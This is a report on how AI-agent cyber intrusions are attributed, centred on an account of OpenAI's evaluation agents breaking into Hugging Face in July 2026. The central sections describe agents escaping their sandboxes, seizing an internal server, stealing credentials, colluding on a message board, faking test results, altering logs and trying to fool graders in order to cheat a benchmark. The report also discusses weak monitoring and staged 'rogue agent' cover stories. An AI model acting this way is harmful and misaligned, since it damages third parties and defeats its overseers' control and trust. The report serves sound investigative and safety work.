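# AI developers and cloud operators as sources of evidence on who or what caused an incident

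## What attribution asks, and what developers and cloud operators can see

In computer security, attribution means establishing which system, account, person or state was responsible for an incident, with a stated degree of confidence. Investigators usually start from the traces an intruder leaves on the victim's machines and work outwards. This is harder when the intruder is an AI agent, which is an AI model connected to tools, such as a browser or a command line, that carries out a task over many steps. An agent may break into a network because a person told it to, because a stranger planted instructions in a web page it read, or because breaking in, though forbidden, helped it reach a harmless goal. These cases can look the same to the victim.

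AI developers and cloud operators often hold the records that would distinguish between the possible causes of an incident. A developer trains an AI model and usually serves it to customers over the internet, keeping a usage log that records the account, time, input and output of each request. A cloud operator rents out computers on which others run software, including AI agents and models. Either company may have its own interest in the outcome of the investigation, and either may be in a different country from the victim.

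### The questions inside "who did it?"

*Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin, 2016) distinguishes three possible answers to who was responsible for an intrusion: the machine it came from, the perpetrator who started it, and the adversary who is ultimately to blame. Identifying one often helps identify the next but does not settle it. With an AI agent, a model and an account come between the machine and the perpetrator. Investigators may also need to know whether anyone asked for the harmful act, a question that hardly came up with human hackers because they meant to break in.

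Suppose a port in Norway finds one morning that its berth schedule is gone and that someone copied its customer list overnight. The port's logs lead to a server in Frankfurt that a cloud operator rents out by the hour. The server was running an AI agent that used an American developer's model. The developer's usage log ties the agent's requests to the account of a design studio in Toronto, but the studio was not involved. A freelance programmer in Lisbon had stolen its access key to save on fees. She was collecting shipping data under contract for a ministry in a country on bad terms with Norway. Neither she nor the ministry wanted a break-in. She had told the agent to gather the port's schedules by Friday. It reached a login page, tried a default password, copied more data than it needed and deleted the original schedule while clearing away its own temporary files.

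More logs would not settle whether the ministry's state is responsible, because the answer depends on what "responsible" means. Lin sets out a scale of state involvement, adapted from the cyber policy scholar Jason Healey. It runs from states that cannot detect hacking on their territory, through those that tolerate or encourage it, to those that direct it or do it themselves. There is no consensus on how much involvement makes a state responsible.

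International lawyers also distinguish a state's own organs from everyone else. As Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) explain in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, so if a military cyber command fields an autonomous system, it does not matter who or what carried out the particular action. For private actors, the International Court of Justice has applied a much harder test, "effective control" of the operation, and has held that even financing and equipping a group and choosing its targets was not enough. Under that test, the freelancer's contract would probably not make the ministry's state liable. If she had been an officer in its cyber command, the agent's unplanned break-in could well have counted as an act of the state.

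Malik and colleagues also treat whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment as independent questions, so an answer to one does not settle another. They cite the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, for the related caution that tracing an operation to government computers is usually not enough to show that the government was behind it.

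The account holder and the person giving instructions can be different people even when nothing has been stolen. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that deleted its owner's entire mail server at the request of someone else, without the owner's knowledge or consent. The person giving instructions doesn't need access to the agent either. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker can steer an agent without controlling it by putting malicious instructions into outside data that the agent will read during its task. The paper notes that conventional security reporting assumes a clear attacker and a clear victim, but the owner of an agent steered this way is in a sense both.

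*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events and codes the AI system's role in each. The agent itself acted in 380 of them, and in 36 a person acted on what the AI had produced. The compilers flagged the AI's role as debatable in 113 records. They also coded 92 records as safety failures in which no adversary supplied a trigger. The catalogue includes only events that people disclosed and the compilers found, so it can't show how often agents go wrong, but it gives reason not to assume that every incident had an attacker.

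### Who holds which records

No single party holds all the evidence. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the victim sees the harmful actions, the accounts they came from and the network traffic, none of which identifies the model, the session or the customer. The developer can identify the session and the customer but sees only what passes through its own service. Lin describes a similar limit for internet providers, which may have a subscriber's name, address and payment details but cannot read an attachment that the subscriber encrypted before sending. A provider may also keep its log of which customer held which internet address for only a short time, and many customers may share one address. A cloud operator is in a similar position, except that the rented machine is in its own building, where investigators with legal authority may be able to copy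 it.

| Party | What its records can contain | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Actions on its own systems, with times; files and commands left behind; the address of the last machine in the chain | The model, session and account behind the actions; any machine further back; the instructions |
| Developer | Each request to the model, with input, output, time, session and account; sign-up and payment details | What the agent did in the outside world; the customer's tools and software; text that the customer's software removed or rewrote before sending; who was really using the account |
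| Cloud operator | Customer and payment details; which machines ran, when, and at which addresses; amount and destination of traffic | The content of encrypted traffic; in the ordinary course, what programs do inside a rented machine; the customer's purpose |
| Relay service, such as an anonymising network or a reseller of model access | The connection that came in and the one that went out; for a reseller, its own customer's account and possibly the requests | Anything before the previous link or after the next one |

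In the port's case, the cloud operator could supply whatever name the freelancer had given it, and the developer would correctly supply the name of an innocent studio in Toronto. But the developer would also have the sentence asking for the schedules by Friday, which the other companies in the chain would not necessarily have. A model has to receive its task as text, so when an agent uses a developer's model over the internet, the usage log normally contains some version of what the agent was told. That makes the developer the natural place to look for evidence of whether anyone ordered the harm.

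The developer's log can show that the model wrote a command to delete a file, but not that any machine ran it. The agent's software may have blocked the command, and that software also determines what the model receives as the "result". A careful attacker can place a program between the agent and the model to remove or reword anything revealing, or split a job across several accounts so that no single session looks harmful. If the attacker runs an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on his own machines, the developer has no log.

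The fullest record is the transcript, a complete step-by-step account of one run that includes the instructions, the model's reasoning text, and the tool calls and their results. Whoever ran the agent holds it, if it was saved. Pustozerova and colleagues, drawing on 23 experts, would also record what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, which tasks it delegated to other agents, and how much autonomy it had. They warn that an agent's parts may run in parallel on systems whose clocks disagree, which can make it hard to tell whether an instruction came before or after an act. In an ordinary crime, the suspect holds the transcript and has a strong reason to delete it. The developer has both the log and the transcript when the agents are its own, as they were when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

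Combining evidence from different organisations is slow even when everyone is honest. A developer cannot efficiently use a victim's report to find the relevant session among the many running at the same time. Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods (platform records, money trails, court orders) are enough for individual incidents, and that human attackers create the same gap. They worry about volume because each case needs its own investigation across several organisations, while agents act at machine speed.

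### How investigators reach a judgment

Lin argues that technical traces can identify machines, but attributing an intrusion to a person or government takes other evidence, such as resemblance to earlier intrusions, the intruders' habits and mistakes, informants, intercepted messages, and a political judgment about who stood to gain. *Six Signals for Threat Attribution*, a practitioner's guide, sorts the evidence into the victim, the intent behind the targeting, the intruder's working methods, the tools, traces of identity, and infrastructure. Each clue is weak alone, so the strength of the case depends on how many independent clues agree.

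Lin's worked example is the security firm Mandiant's 2013 attribution of a long espionage campaign to Unit 61398 of China's army. Mandiant's analysts grouped the intrusions by file fingerprints and internet addresses, traced much of the traffic to address blocks in Shanghai, and found that most of the intruders' remote sessions used a Chinese keyboard setting. To get from a place and a language to an institution, they compared the stolen data with the industries China had named as strategic, then checked whether the group fit the unit's mission, resources and location. Mandiant claimed high confidence but allowed that another well-funded organisation of Chinese speakers might have been doing the same work nearby.

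In American intelligence reports, "high confidence" generally means that a judgment rests on high-quality information, or that the nature of the issue permits a solid judgment, according to the definitions Lin reproduces. The judgment can still be wrong. Moderate confidence means that the sources are credible and the story is plausible, but the information is not good enough or well enough corroborated to justify higher confidence. Low confidence means that the information is doubtful or fragmentary, or that the sources have serious problems. How much confidence is enough depends on what the decision-maker intends to do, and officials often have to respond with only moderate or low confidence. They also have to respond early, when judgments are least reliable because the evidence is still coming in.

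*Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, a study by the think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung of how governments accuse one another in public, found that states mentioned technical evidence only occasionally and gave a level of confidence in only a few cases. Private firms publish more, but Lin points out that their reports are also marketing and that no independent body has to check them. Both weaknesses would apply equally to an AI developer's reports.

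AI agents make it harder to infer from the quality of an attack what kind of people were behind it. Analysts attributed Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged centrifuges in Iran, to states partly because it was so sophisticated. As Lin recounts, it struck only particular configurations of Siemens controllers, hid the damage from the operators, and used several previously unknown software flaws, which attackers normally save. Few organisations could hire that much expertise, so the list of suspects was short. Once anyone can rent considerable expertise from an AI developer, a skilled attack is weaker evidence of a large team. Chocron and colleagues cite a lone operator who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to compromise several Mexican government bodies. An investigator with evidence only from the victims might reasonably have guessed that a team was responsible.

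Persistence has the same problem. Weeks of patient probing around the clock used to suggest staff working in shifts, but an agent can now do this alone. Activity that matches office hours in some city, a keyboard setting, a characteristic misspelling and a favourite tool are all traits of people. An agent's habits come largely from its model, which the developer's other customers also use, so two attacks that look like the work of one group may come from unrelated attackers using the same model.

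It is uncertain how much AI weakens the evidence that an attack's style gives about the attacker. Knowledge of a particular factory's equipment is still hard to get, servers still have to be paid for, and a spy in the right ministry is as useful as before. The deliberations of an agent on a hosted model also pass through the developer's computers, whereas a human hacker's leave no copy with a third party. Some of the evidence has therefore moved from the style of the attack, which any competent analyst can study, to records that one company holds.

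### When no state gave the order

Wrongly attributing an incident does the most harm between governments that already expect the worst of each other. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which RAND, an American policy research organisation, tested this over two months from spring 2025. Players took the roles of the cabinet-level officials who advise the US President on national security. They learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure such as water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that the government was struggling to identify who was responsible. One week later in game time, they were told that the attack was caused by AI agents outside anyone's control, which were spreading through networks worldwide and had no known motive.

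In the first phase every group argued over whether China was responsible. If it was, players said, the attack was an act of war and called for an assertive response to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue agent was responsible, they wanted China's rapid cooperation in locking down networks before the agent spread. They thought a government could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close collaboration. Wrongly blaming China in the first days would have provoked a state that had not ordered the attack and lost the partner needed against the real cause.

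The evidence is modest, because only seventeen of the fifty or so players were current or former officials, the rest were analysts, and nobody played the Chinese government. A scenario built around a rogue AI will also lead players to worry about rogue AI. Still, the dilemma does not depend on the details of the game, and a real government would probably do as the players did and ask about China first, before any evidence pointed there.

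Lin compares a state wrongly accused of ordering an AI agent's attack to one whose warship fires on a foreign vessel in peacetime. Other governments will presume that the ship's state is responsible, and if that state blames a rogue captain, it has to prove it, for example by disclosing the captain's orders, the message traffic and the bridge recordings. For an agent, the equivalent records are the transcript and the usage log, but the accused state may have neither, because they may belong to a private developer in the accuser's own country. Lin notes that authoritarian governments in particular tend to regard American firms as speaking for Washington, so Beijing would give little credence to a log that pointed to China. A state that did order an attack could also claim that its agent had gone astray, or stage a false flag operation to make a runaway AI appear responsible.

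Some of the players at RAND looked for measures that would be right no matter who was to blame, such as hardening critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. For the other measures, they wanted two capabilities they did not think the government had: a reliable way to trace an agent to its origin or owner, and a way to tell an accident from an intentional attack. They expected that the government would need the AI companies' expertise, and information from the owners of the affected networks, to gain either capability.

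## The Hugging Face intrusion: how the source was identified

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets, faced a small-scale version of the problem RAND had set its players. An AI agent had broken into its systems, and the company did not know whose agent it was. The break-in came from agents that OpenAI was running to test how well its models could hack, but OpenAI did not know about the break-in either. The two companies found out on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended, when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about what it thought was a different problem.

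### What Hugging Face had by 16 July

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on Thursday 16 July. It wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent had carried out all of it, apparently with software built for security research. Hugging Face did not know which model the agent used. The model might have been a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or an unrestricted open-weight one, for which no developer would hold a usage log. The company hired outside forensic specialists, reported the matter to law enforcement and named no suspect.

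Hugging Face had plenty of evidence in its log of the attacker's actions, which contained more than 17,000 events. It used its own AI agents to sort through them in hours instead of days. It had tried commercial models first, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which it ran on its own machines. AI developers can evidently delay a victim's investigation without meaning to, even before anyone has asked them for a record.

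Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, gave a fuller count. According to its summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, in about 6,280 clusters, between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July. Not all of these actions took place on Hugging Face's systems. About 4,900 of them fall on 9 and 10 July, according to the daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. In the chronology in OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents first got data out of a Hugging Face production server on 11 July.

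Hugging Face could see the earlier days because the agents had worked from an outside machine, a poorly protected application run by a customer of the cloud operator Modal, and had left logs there. Hugging Face was lucky to retrieve some of these logs while shutting the intrusion down. Much of the material was unreadable until Hugging Face worked out how the agents had encoded it. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that Hugging Face found after decoding them.

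### The warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had seen its agents misbehave well before July. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them away from the rest of the network. Many could fetch software packages only through an internal server running Artifactory. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another as files on that server, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet, which was forbidden. An internal team noticed both at about that time.

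On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software, and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

The agents' traffic then knocked Artifactory offline late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that the agents had gained administrator control of the server. The responders took the server down, preserved its storage and revoked the passwords and access keys the agents had been using. OpenAI reported the flaw to the vendor on 6 July and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again a few minutes after midnight Universal Time on 8 July.

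These warnings came before the break-in at Hugging Face. They could have led OpenAI to prevent it, or primed its security staff to suspect their own agents when they read Hugging Face's disclosure. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and gives several reasons why they did not. The leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' message board, and such behaviour did not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. OpenAI also monitored the reasoning of its internal coding agents much more closely than that of agents in research runs.

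OpenAI adds that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is weak evidence about the next case, because OpenAI was testing its own system on a case whose outcome it already knew. The June alert is more informative. Responders traced a strange network pattern to the particular evaluation behind it, so OpenAI's records were good enough to identify the source of trouble on its own network, but the staff who identified the source did not treat the trouble as serious.

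Two details would have complicated any earlier match. Many of the runs shared a single Artifactory credential, so an entry under it would not by itself show which agent had acted. On 26 May, agents from an unrelated research run had also used leaked Hugging Face access tokens to create a repository and set up a relay on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion, but an investigator who found those traces first could have used them to attribute the intrusion to the right company.

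### From a customer's question to a match

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach affected its data. Nobody had yet connected OpenAI to the breach, and the disclosure gave OpenAI little to search for. Hugging Face had extracted indicators of compromise, the technical traces by which others can recognise an attack, but had not made them public, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026). Publishing them might have produced a match three or four days sooner, but it might also have warned the intruder and exposed the owners of accounts the intruder had used.

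At 12:03 on 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool raised the alert that led to the source of the intrusion. It flagged unusual activity linked to Artifactory, where agents were breaking into more of OpenAI's internal infrastructure. OpenAI says these attacks were not part of the events that led to the Hugging Face breach. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, when they finished with Hugging Face, this alert would not have sounded, and someone else might have had to find the link.

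Responders began shutting down the ExploitGym runs that evening. They also found that agents had sent a stolen signing key to an account on an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls "Organization 1". The account belonged to a user whose credential had leaked, and the agents had been keeping files there since 9 July. On 20 July, responders found credentials for Hugging Face among files that OpenAI had preserved from the account, and they contacted Hugging Face.

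Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked and replaced two of those credentials while cleaning up after an intruder. It added that OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account had come up in its investigation. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) also reports, based on OpenAI's August talk at the Black Hat security conference, that OpenAI asked for the credentials to be revoked and learned from the reply what its agents had done.

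| Trace | On OpenAI's side | On Hugging Face's side | What it leaves open alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Hugging Face credentials | Among the files that agents had put in the storage account | Already rotated in response to the intrusion | A second thief could have obtained the same credentials |
| The storage account | A staging area for the agents | Appeared in the investigation | Its credential had leaked, so others could have used it |
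| Name of the Artifactory server | OpenAI's own server, which agents had taken over | Appeared in the investigation | An outsider could have broken into the server and used it as a relay |

The credentials and the account are not fully independent clues, because OpenAI found one inside the other. OpenAI writes only that the matching credentials made it "possible" that the companies were investigating the same incident, and that the server name and the account strengthened the case. The server name matters most because it is the only trace that leads to OpenAI in particular. To rule out an outsider who had taken over the server, investigators also needed OpenAI's records of what its agents were doing at the time. Those records show that agents posted fresh Hugging Face credentials on their message board at 05:04 on 11 July, less than half an hour after the first data came out.

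A day later, OpenAI (2026) publicly announced that its models were responsible and that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The team did discover the attack on OpenAI's own systems internally, but according to OpenAI's later account, the company recognised the Hugging Face breach only with the help of Hugging Face's reply.

Hugging Face and OpenAI were mostly describing different parts of one route into Hugging Face, though their public accounts seemed to conflict at first. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that the two companies had described materially different routes. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* said that Hugging Face had given the victim's view and OpenAI had supplied the part that Hugging Face could not. The timeline of 27 July joined the two parts into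 a single campaign that went through other parties' machines and then into Hugging Face.

By then the companies were working together. OpenAI says it contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem, so the agreement between their later reports is weaker evidence than the match of 20 July, when each was looking at records it had gathered independently. The outside checks were partial. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, while METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risk, examined the agents' behaviour but did not review OpenAI's investigation process. The detailed account of how the match happened therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's word, although Hugging Face has accepted the result.

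### What the victim could have established alone

Hugging Face could show without OpenAI's help that software had carried out the attack, and could list what the intruder had touched. It could probably also have worked out the purpose. According to the summary that Schneier quotes, the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym and a related test, CyberGym. The logs from the outside machine also included answers that the agents had submitted for marking.

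People with no access to either company's systems found similar clues. According to a sponsored article in SC Media, threat researchers found two public repositories that the agents had used as storage, and retrieved 510 of the 544 files they catalogued there. One tool among them searched Hugging Face's systems for the name of the test and of the group that publishes its grading service. The files covered less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted more than four days, and the researchers wrote after OpenAI's announcement, so they knew what to look for. Still, a patient outsider could have come to suspect that the agents were trying to cheat on a test.

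It is much harder to say whose test it was. Any organisation with the benchmark and a capable model might have been running it, and the benchmark's maintainers would have been natural suspects. Dubach recounts in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that on 30 July Hugging Face corrected what its timeline had said about third parties. The version Schneier quotes states that ExploitGym's maintainers were not involved in running the evaluation environment.

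Tracing the accounts used in the intrusion would have led Hugging Face or the police to people whose passwords had leaked, not to the source. The agents had collected leaked credentials belonging to Hugging Face users, and OpenAI said in its update of 28 July that the agents had also used leaked credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face first noticed the server name, or whether anyone there recognised whose server it was. On 20 July Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had made no public attribution and had not said what kind of model was involved. It may not have found the name by then, or it may have been reluctant to accuse a major AI company based on one clue. Even if it had gone to OpenAI at once, it could not have discovered by itself which models had acted. OpenAI later identified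 them as GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which it was already selling, and an unreleased research model that carried out most of the intrusion.

### If OpenAI had kept no records or stayed silent

No source can settle what would have happened in that case, so the rest of this section is inference.

If OpenAI had recognised its agents' work and said nothing, the public account would probably have stayed as it was on 16 July, with an unknown operator using an unknown model. Commentators would probably have continued to draw lessons from that account, as they had begun to do before the source was public. Axios had linked the case to the prospect of state hackers and criminals building such agents. ETV Bharat's *Hugging Face Confirms AI Agent-Driven Data Breach, Sparking Cyber Guardrails Debate* (2026) reported that David Sacks, who co-chairs the US President's council of science advisers, was complaining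 about safety restrictions on American models that Chinese ones did not face.

Investigators might well have suspected espionage, because the agents took private source code and credentials for Hugging Face's cloud, databases and internal messaging, which a spy or competitor would want. The researchers in SC Media concluded that nothing in the files alone distinguished the agents' tools from those of an attacker with much broader aims. Analysts who inferred the thief from what was stolen, as Mandiant did with Unit 61398, could have wrongly blamed a state or a rival company. The traces of the test were evidence against espionage, but an analyst could have explained them as a cover story or as a spy's interest in how AI developers measure their models.

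Schneier thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. The damage to Hugging Face would have been the same. A Chinese developer's server name in Hugging Face's logs would have raised the same doubts as OpenAI's, including whether someone else was using the server, but fewer people in Washington would have waited for those doubts to be resolved.

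OpenAI probably could not have stayed silent indefinitely. The police had a complaint, Hugging Face's forensic specialists were at work, and the server name gave both a reason to question OpenAI. But legally forcing the company to answer could have taken a long time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that, even after OpenAI had confessed, the Alabama attorney general's office sent its subpoena only in the last week of August. Other state attorneys general had asked the company to preserve its documents. In the meantime, Hugging Face would have had to decide whom to suspect.

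Missing records would have done more lasting harm than silence, because OpenAI could not have made up for them even by being honest. It could have pointed out that it was running ExploitGym that week and that the intruder had looked for ExploitGym's answers. Most people would have found this persuasive, and a careful investigator might have concluded with moderate confidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible. But nobody could have ruled out an outsider in control of the server or an employee with a grudge, or shown whether a person had told the agents to go after Hugging Face.

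The agents also gained access that may have put the records at risk. At 14:43 on 19 July, less than three hours after the alert, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used the sensor credentials, and its staff already had the alert by then.

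## Reading the agents' transcripts: did anyone direct the attack?

OpenAI kept its records, and nine days after matching them with Hugging Face's, it began letting outsiders read them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found in six days on the company's premises. Nobody asked them to prove that no person had ordered the attack, but anyone looking for a person behind the agents would need the same records.

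### What OpenAI let the researchers see

OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, though almost everything the researchers read dated from 7 July or later. The period excluded the agents' misbehaviour in May and their later attacks on OpenAI's own network. The researchers' two main sets of data were a copy of the agents' message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning text, or chain of thought.

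OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the board, and about 700 of those took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI first gave the researchers about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see what this selection had left out, the researchers drew messages from the board at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the researchers could find the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the 285 transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the researchers back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. With these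 added, the researchers traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that sent them, and six more to an agent. Outsiders can run this kind of check without access to a company's systems if the company gives them two records that should agree.

The researchers had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and could not run the research model. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the researchers noticed nothing to contradict this. Most of the transcripts lacked some activity, partly because the agents' machines sometimes reset and lost recent entries. The researchers estimate that they had a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board. Agents also tried to alter the logs of their own actions. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors use, but Wijk and colleagues found faked results, all small and obvious tests,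 in about 7% of the transcripts.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), so the researchers delegated most of the reading to AI analysts running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. One analyst missed a large amount of data while drafting a chart, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The researchers did not find the analysts deliberately deceiving them, but are not confident that they would have noticed.

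OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The researchers' private version quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. They say that, apart from the redactions they flag, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other developers from inviting investigators in affected some drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected to OpenAI's terms. The commenter wanted outside investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, and wanted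 lawmakers to consider requiring this after severe incidents.

### Why the agents attacked

In ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. In many of the tasks, the flaw cannot be used this way. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

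Within hours of setting up the board, agents worked out how to compute the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the benchmark's paper and expected an automatic scorer to check their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. They spent most of the following days looking for ways to fool it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have submitted the computed flags and passed.

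OpenAI's report describes the motive somewhat differently, as stealing solutions to the tasks. The researchers' figures are consistent with both motives. Their AI analysts tagged the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour on 11 July, and found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The main motive was learning about the scorer for around 60% and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The researchers did not have time to check the tags carefully. Either way, the agents were trying to pass a test, so the difference hardly matters for whether a person sent them. It might matter more in a case where one motive suggested cheating and the other espionage.

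### Telling autonomy from direction

To judge whether a person ordered an attack, an investigator can look at the task the agent received, any human messages during the run, the reasons the agent gave, whether the attack served its task, and the timing. In this case, all of these suggest that the agent acted on its own, but each leaves room for another explanation.

The instructions told the agents to use only the specified flaw and said that any other approach would fail. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Outsiders cannot check this against the full instructions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI did not publish its prompt and that companies can adapt the benchmark's standard templates. Even a published prompt would not rule out hidden instructions. In principle, someone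 could train a model to seek out a particular target, and in the transcript the agent would seem to go there of its own accord. OpenAI says it trained the research model for persistence and for working with other agents, which could explain the behaviour without any hidden purpose. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI redacted parts of their account of how it had trained and used the model.

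A message from a user telling an agent mid-run to try Hugging Face's servers would show that a person directed the attack, but the agents apparently had nobody to talk to during runs of up to several days. One that considered reporting a breach wrote, "We can notify? No user." A person could still have posted an order on the message board, which did not verify who was writing. On 13 July one agent admitted to having posted under another's name by mistake. The tracing exercise makes a human participant unlikely, because 99 of the 100 sampled messages appeared to come from known agents. At that rate, though, about 600 of the roughly 63,000 messages would have no known author, and one message is enough to pass on an order. The researchers list twelve searches of the full set of transcripts, none of which was designed to find a person among the agents.

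The researchers list seven kinds of reason that agents gave for joining the attack, and none is an order from a person. However, an agent may adopt an instruction planted by someone else and write it up as its own plan. Agents on the board readily took up plans they found there, and 25 of the 100 that joined at the busiest hour mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour. One coordinator handed out 196 assignments, according to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* (2026). Wijk and colleagues found that nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with that coordinator.

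If a person had started such a chain, the agents further down would have left much the same reasoning, so an investigator has to trace the plan back to its origin. Here it traces back to the agent that had set up the main board. On the morning of 9 July, that agent found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face containing another model's attempts at a similar test, and asked on the board whether anyone had credentials. Its reasoning shows why it wanted them, which is better evidence than hundreds of later statements by agents following its lead.

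**Whether the attack served the task.** The agents wanted to know how OpenAI scored the test. OpenAI was running the test, so nobody there needed to break into another company to find out. The coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's computers might be connected to the programs the agents were supposed to attack, and sent other agents to look. After they found no connection, it seems to have lost interest in the intrusion, although its transcript ends soon afterwards. This also fits an attack that served the task, because a spy would have had reason to stay inside Hugging Face anyway.

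An operator could use this kind of evidence to pass off a deliberate attack as the act of a rogue agent. To get into a company, the operator could set an agent an impossible test, make sure useful material was on the company's servers, switch off the safeguards and wait. The transcript would be complete and genuine, and would show the agent deciding for itself to break in. The evidence of intent would be in the operator's emails and the design of the test, which a developer's usage log would not contain.

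On the morning of 11 July, one agent found a way to read files from a Hugging Face server. Within hours, the share of agents on the board that were taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. A person could hardly have redirected hundreds of agents one by one at that speed. This is evidence that the agents did the work themselves, but it doesn't show whether a person wanted it done. Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80–90% of the work in an espionage campaign has the same limit, since Anthropic attributed that campaign to a Chinese state group.

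Timing can also raise suspicions. At about 01:30 on 12 July a large fraction of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the researchers' AI analysts had ranked as the main coordinators of the attack. The researchers think an outside process ended the runs, but do not know what it was. If the suspect had been a foreign intelligence service, this might have looked like an order to withdraw. The explanation is probably mundane, but finding it would require records the researchers did not have. They also had to estimate the times of individual actions from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In most tests their estimates were accurate to within a minute, but the worst was about nine hours off, which could make an instruction appear to come after the action it caused.

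### What the reasoning text can show

Without the chain of thought, investigators would have known that the agents took credentials and datasets, but would have had to guess why. In their reasoning, agents also repeatedly admitted that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes that it was wrong, before carrying on. According to OpenAI, the models were "highly explicit" in their reasoning about attempts to deceive the test's graders. Investigators usually give more weight to self-incriminating statements because people seldom invent them, and the agents' admissions seem to deserve more weight for a similar reason.

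The agents' reasoning is reliable evidence only if they are not writing it for an audience. The agents went to great lengths to hide their actions from the scorer they imagined, yet a search found none that shaped their reasoning to fool it. Wijk and colleagues are not sure why. They suggest that it may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought, which would give a model little reason to make its reasoning look good. If so, the value of the evidence depends on how the developer trains its models, which an investigator would need to know.

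Even a model that reasons candidly may leave out something that influenced it, or write down a reason that played no part. Agents joining the attack often had no clear account of how it would help, only a broad hope of finding something useful. Their reasoning is also hard to read. The researchers thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project until their third visit, when they learned that it was part of an agent's name. They also marked phrases they could not interpret. They could have overlooked a short order from a person if it was written in the same clipped jargon.

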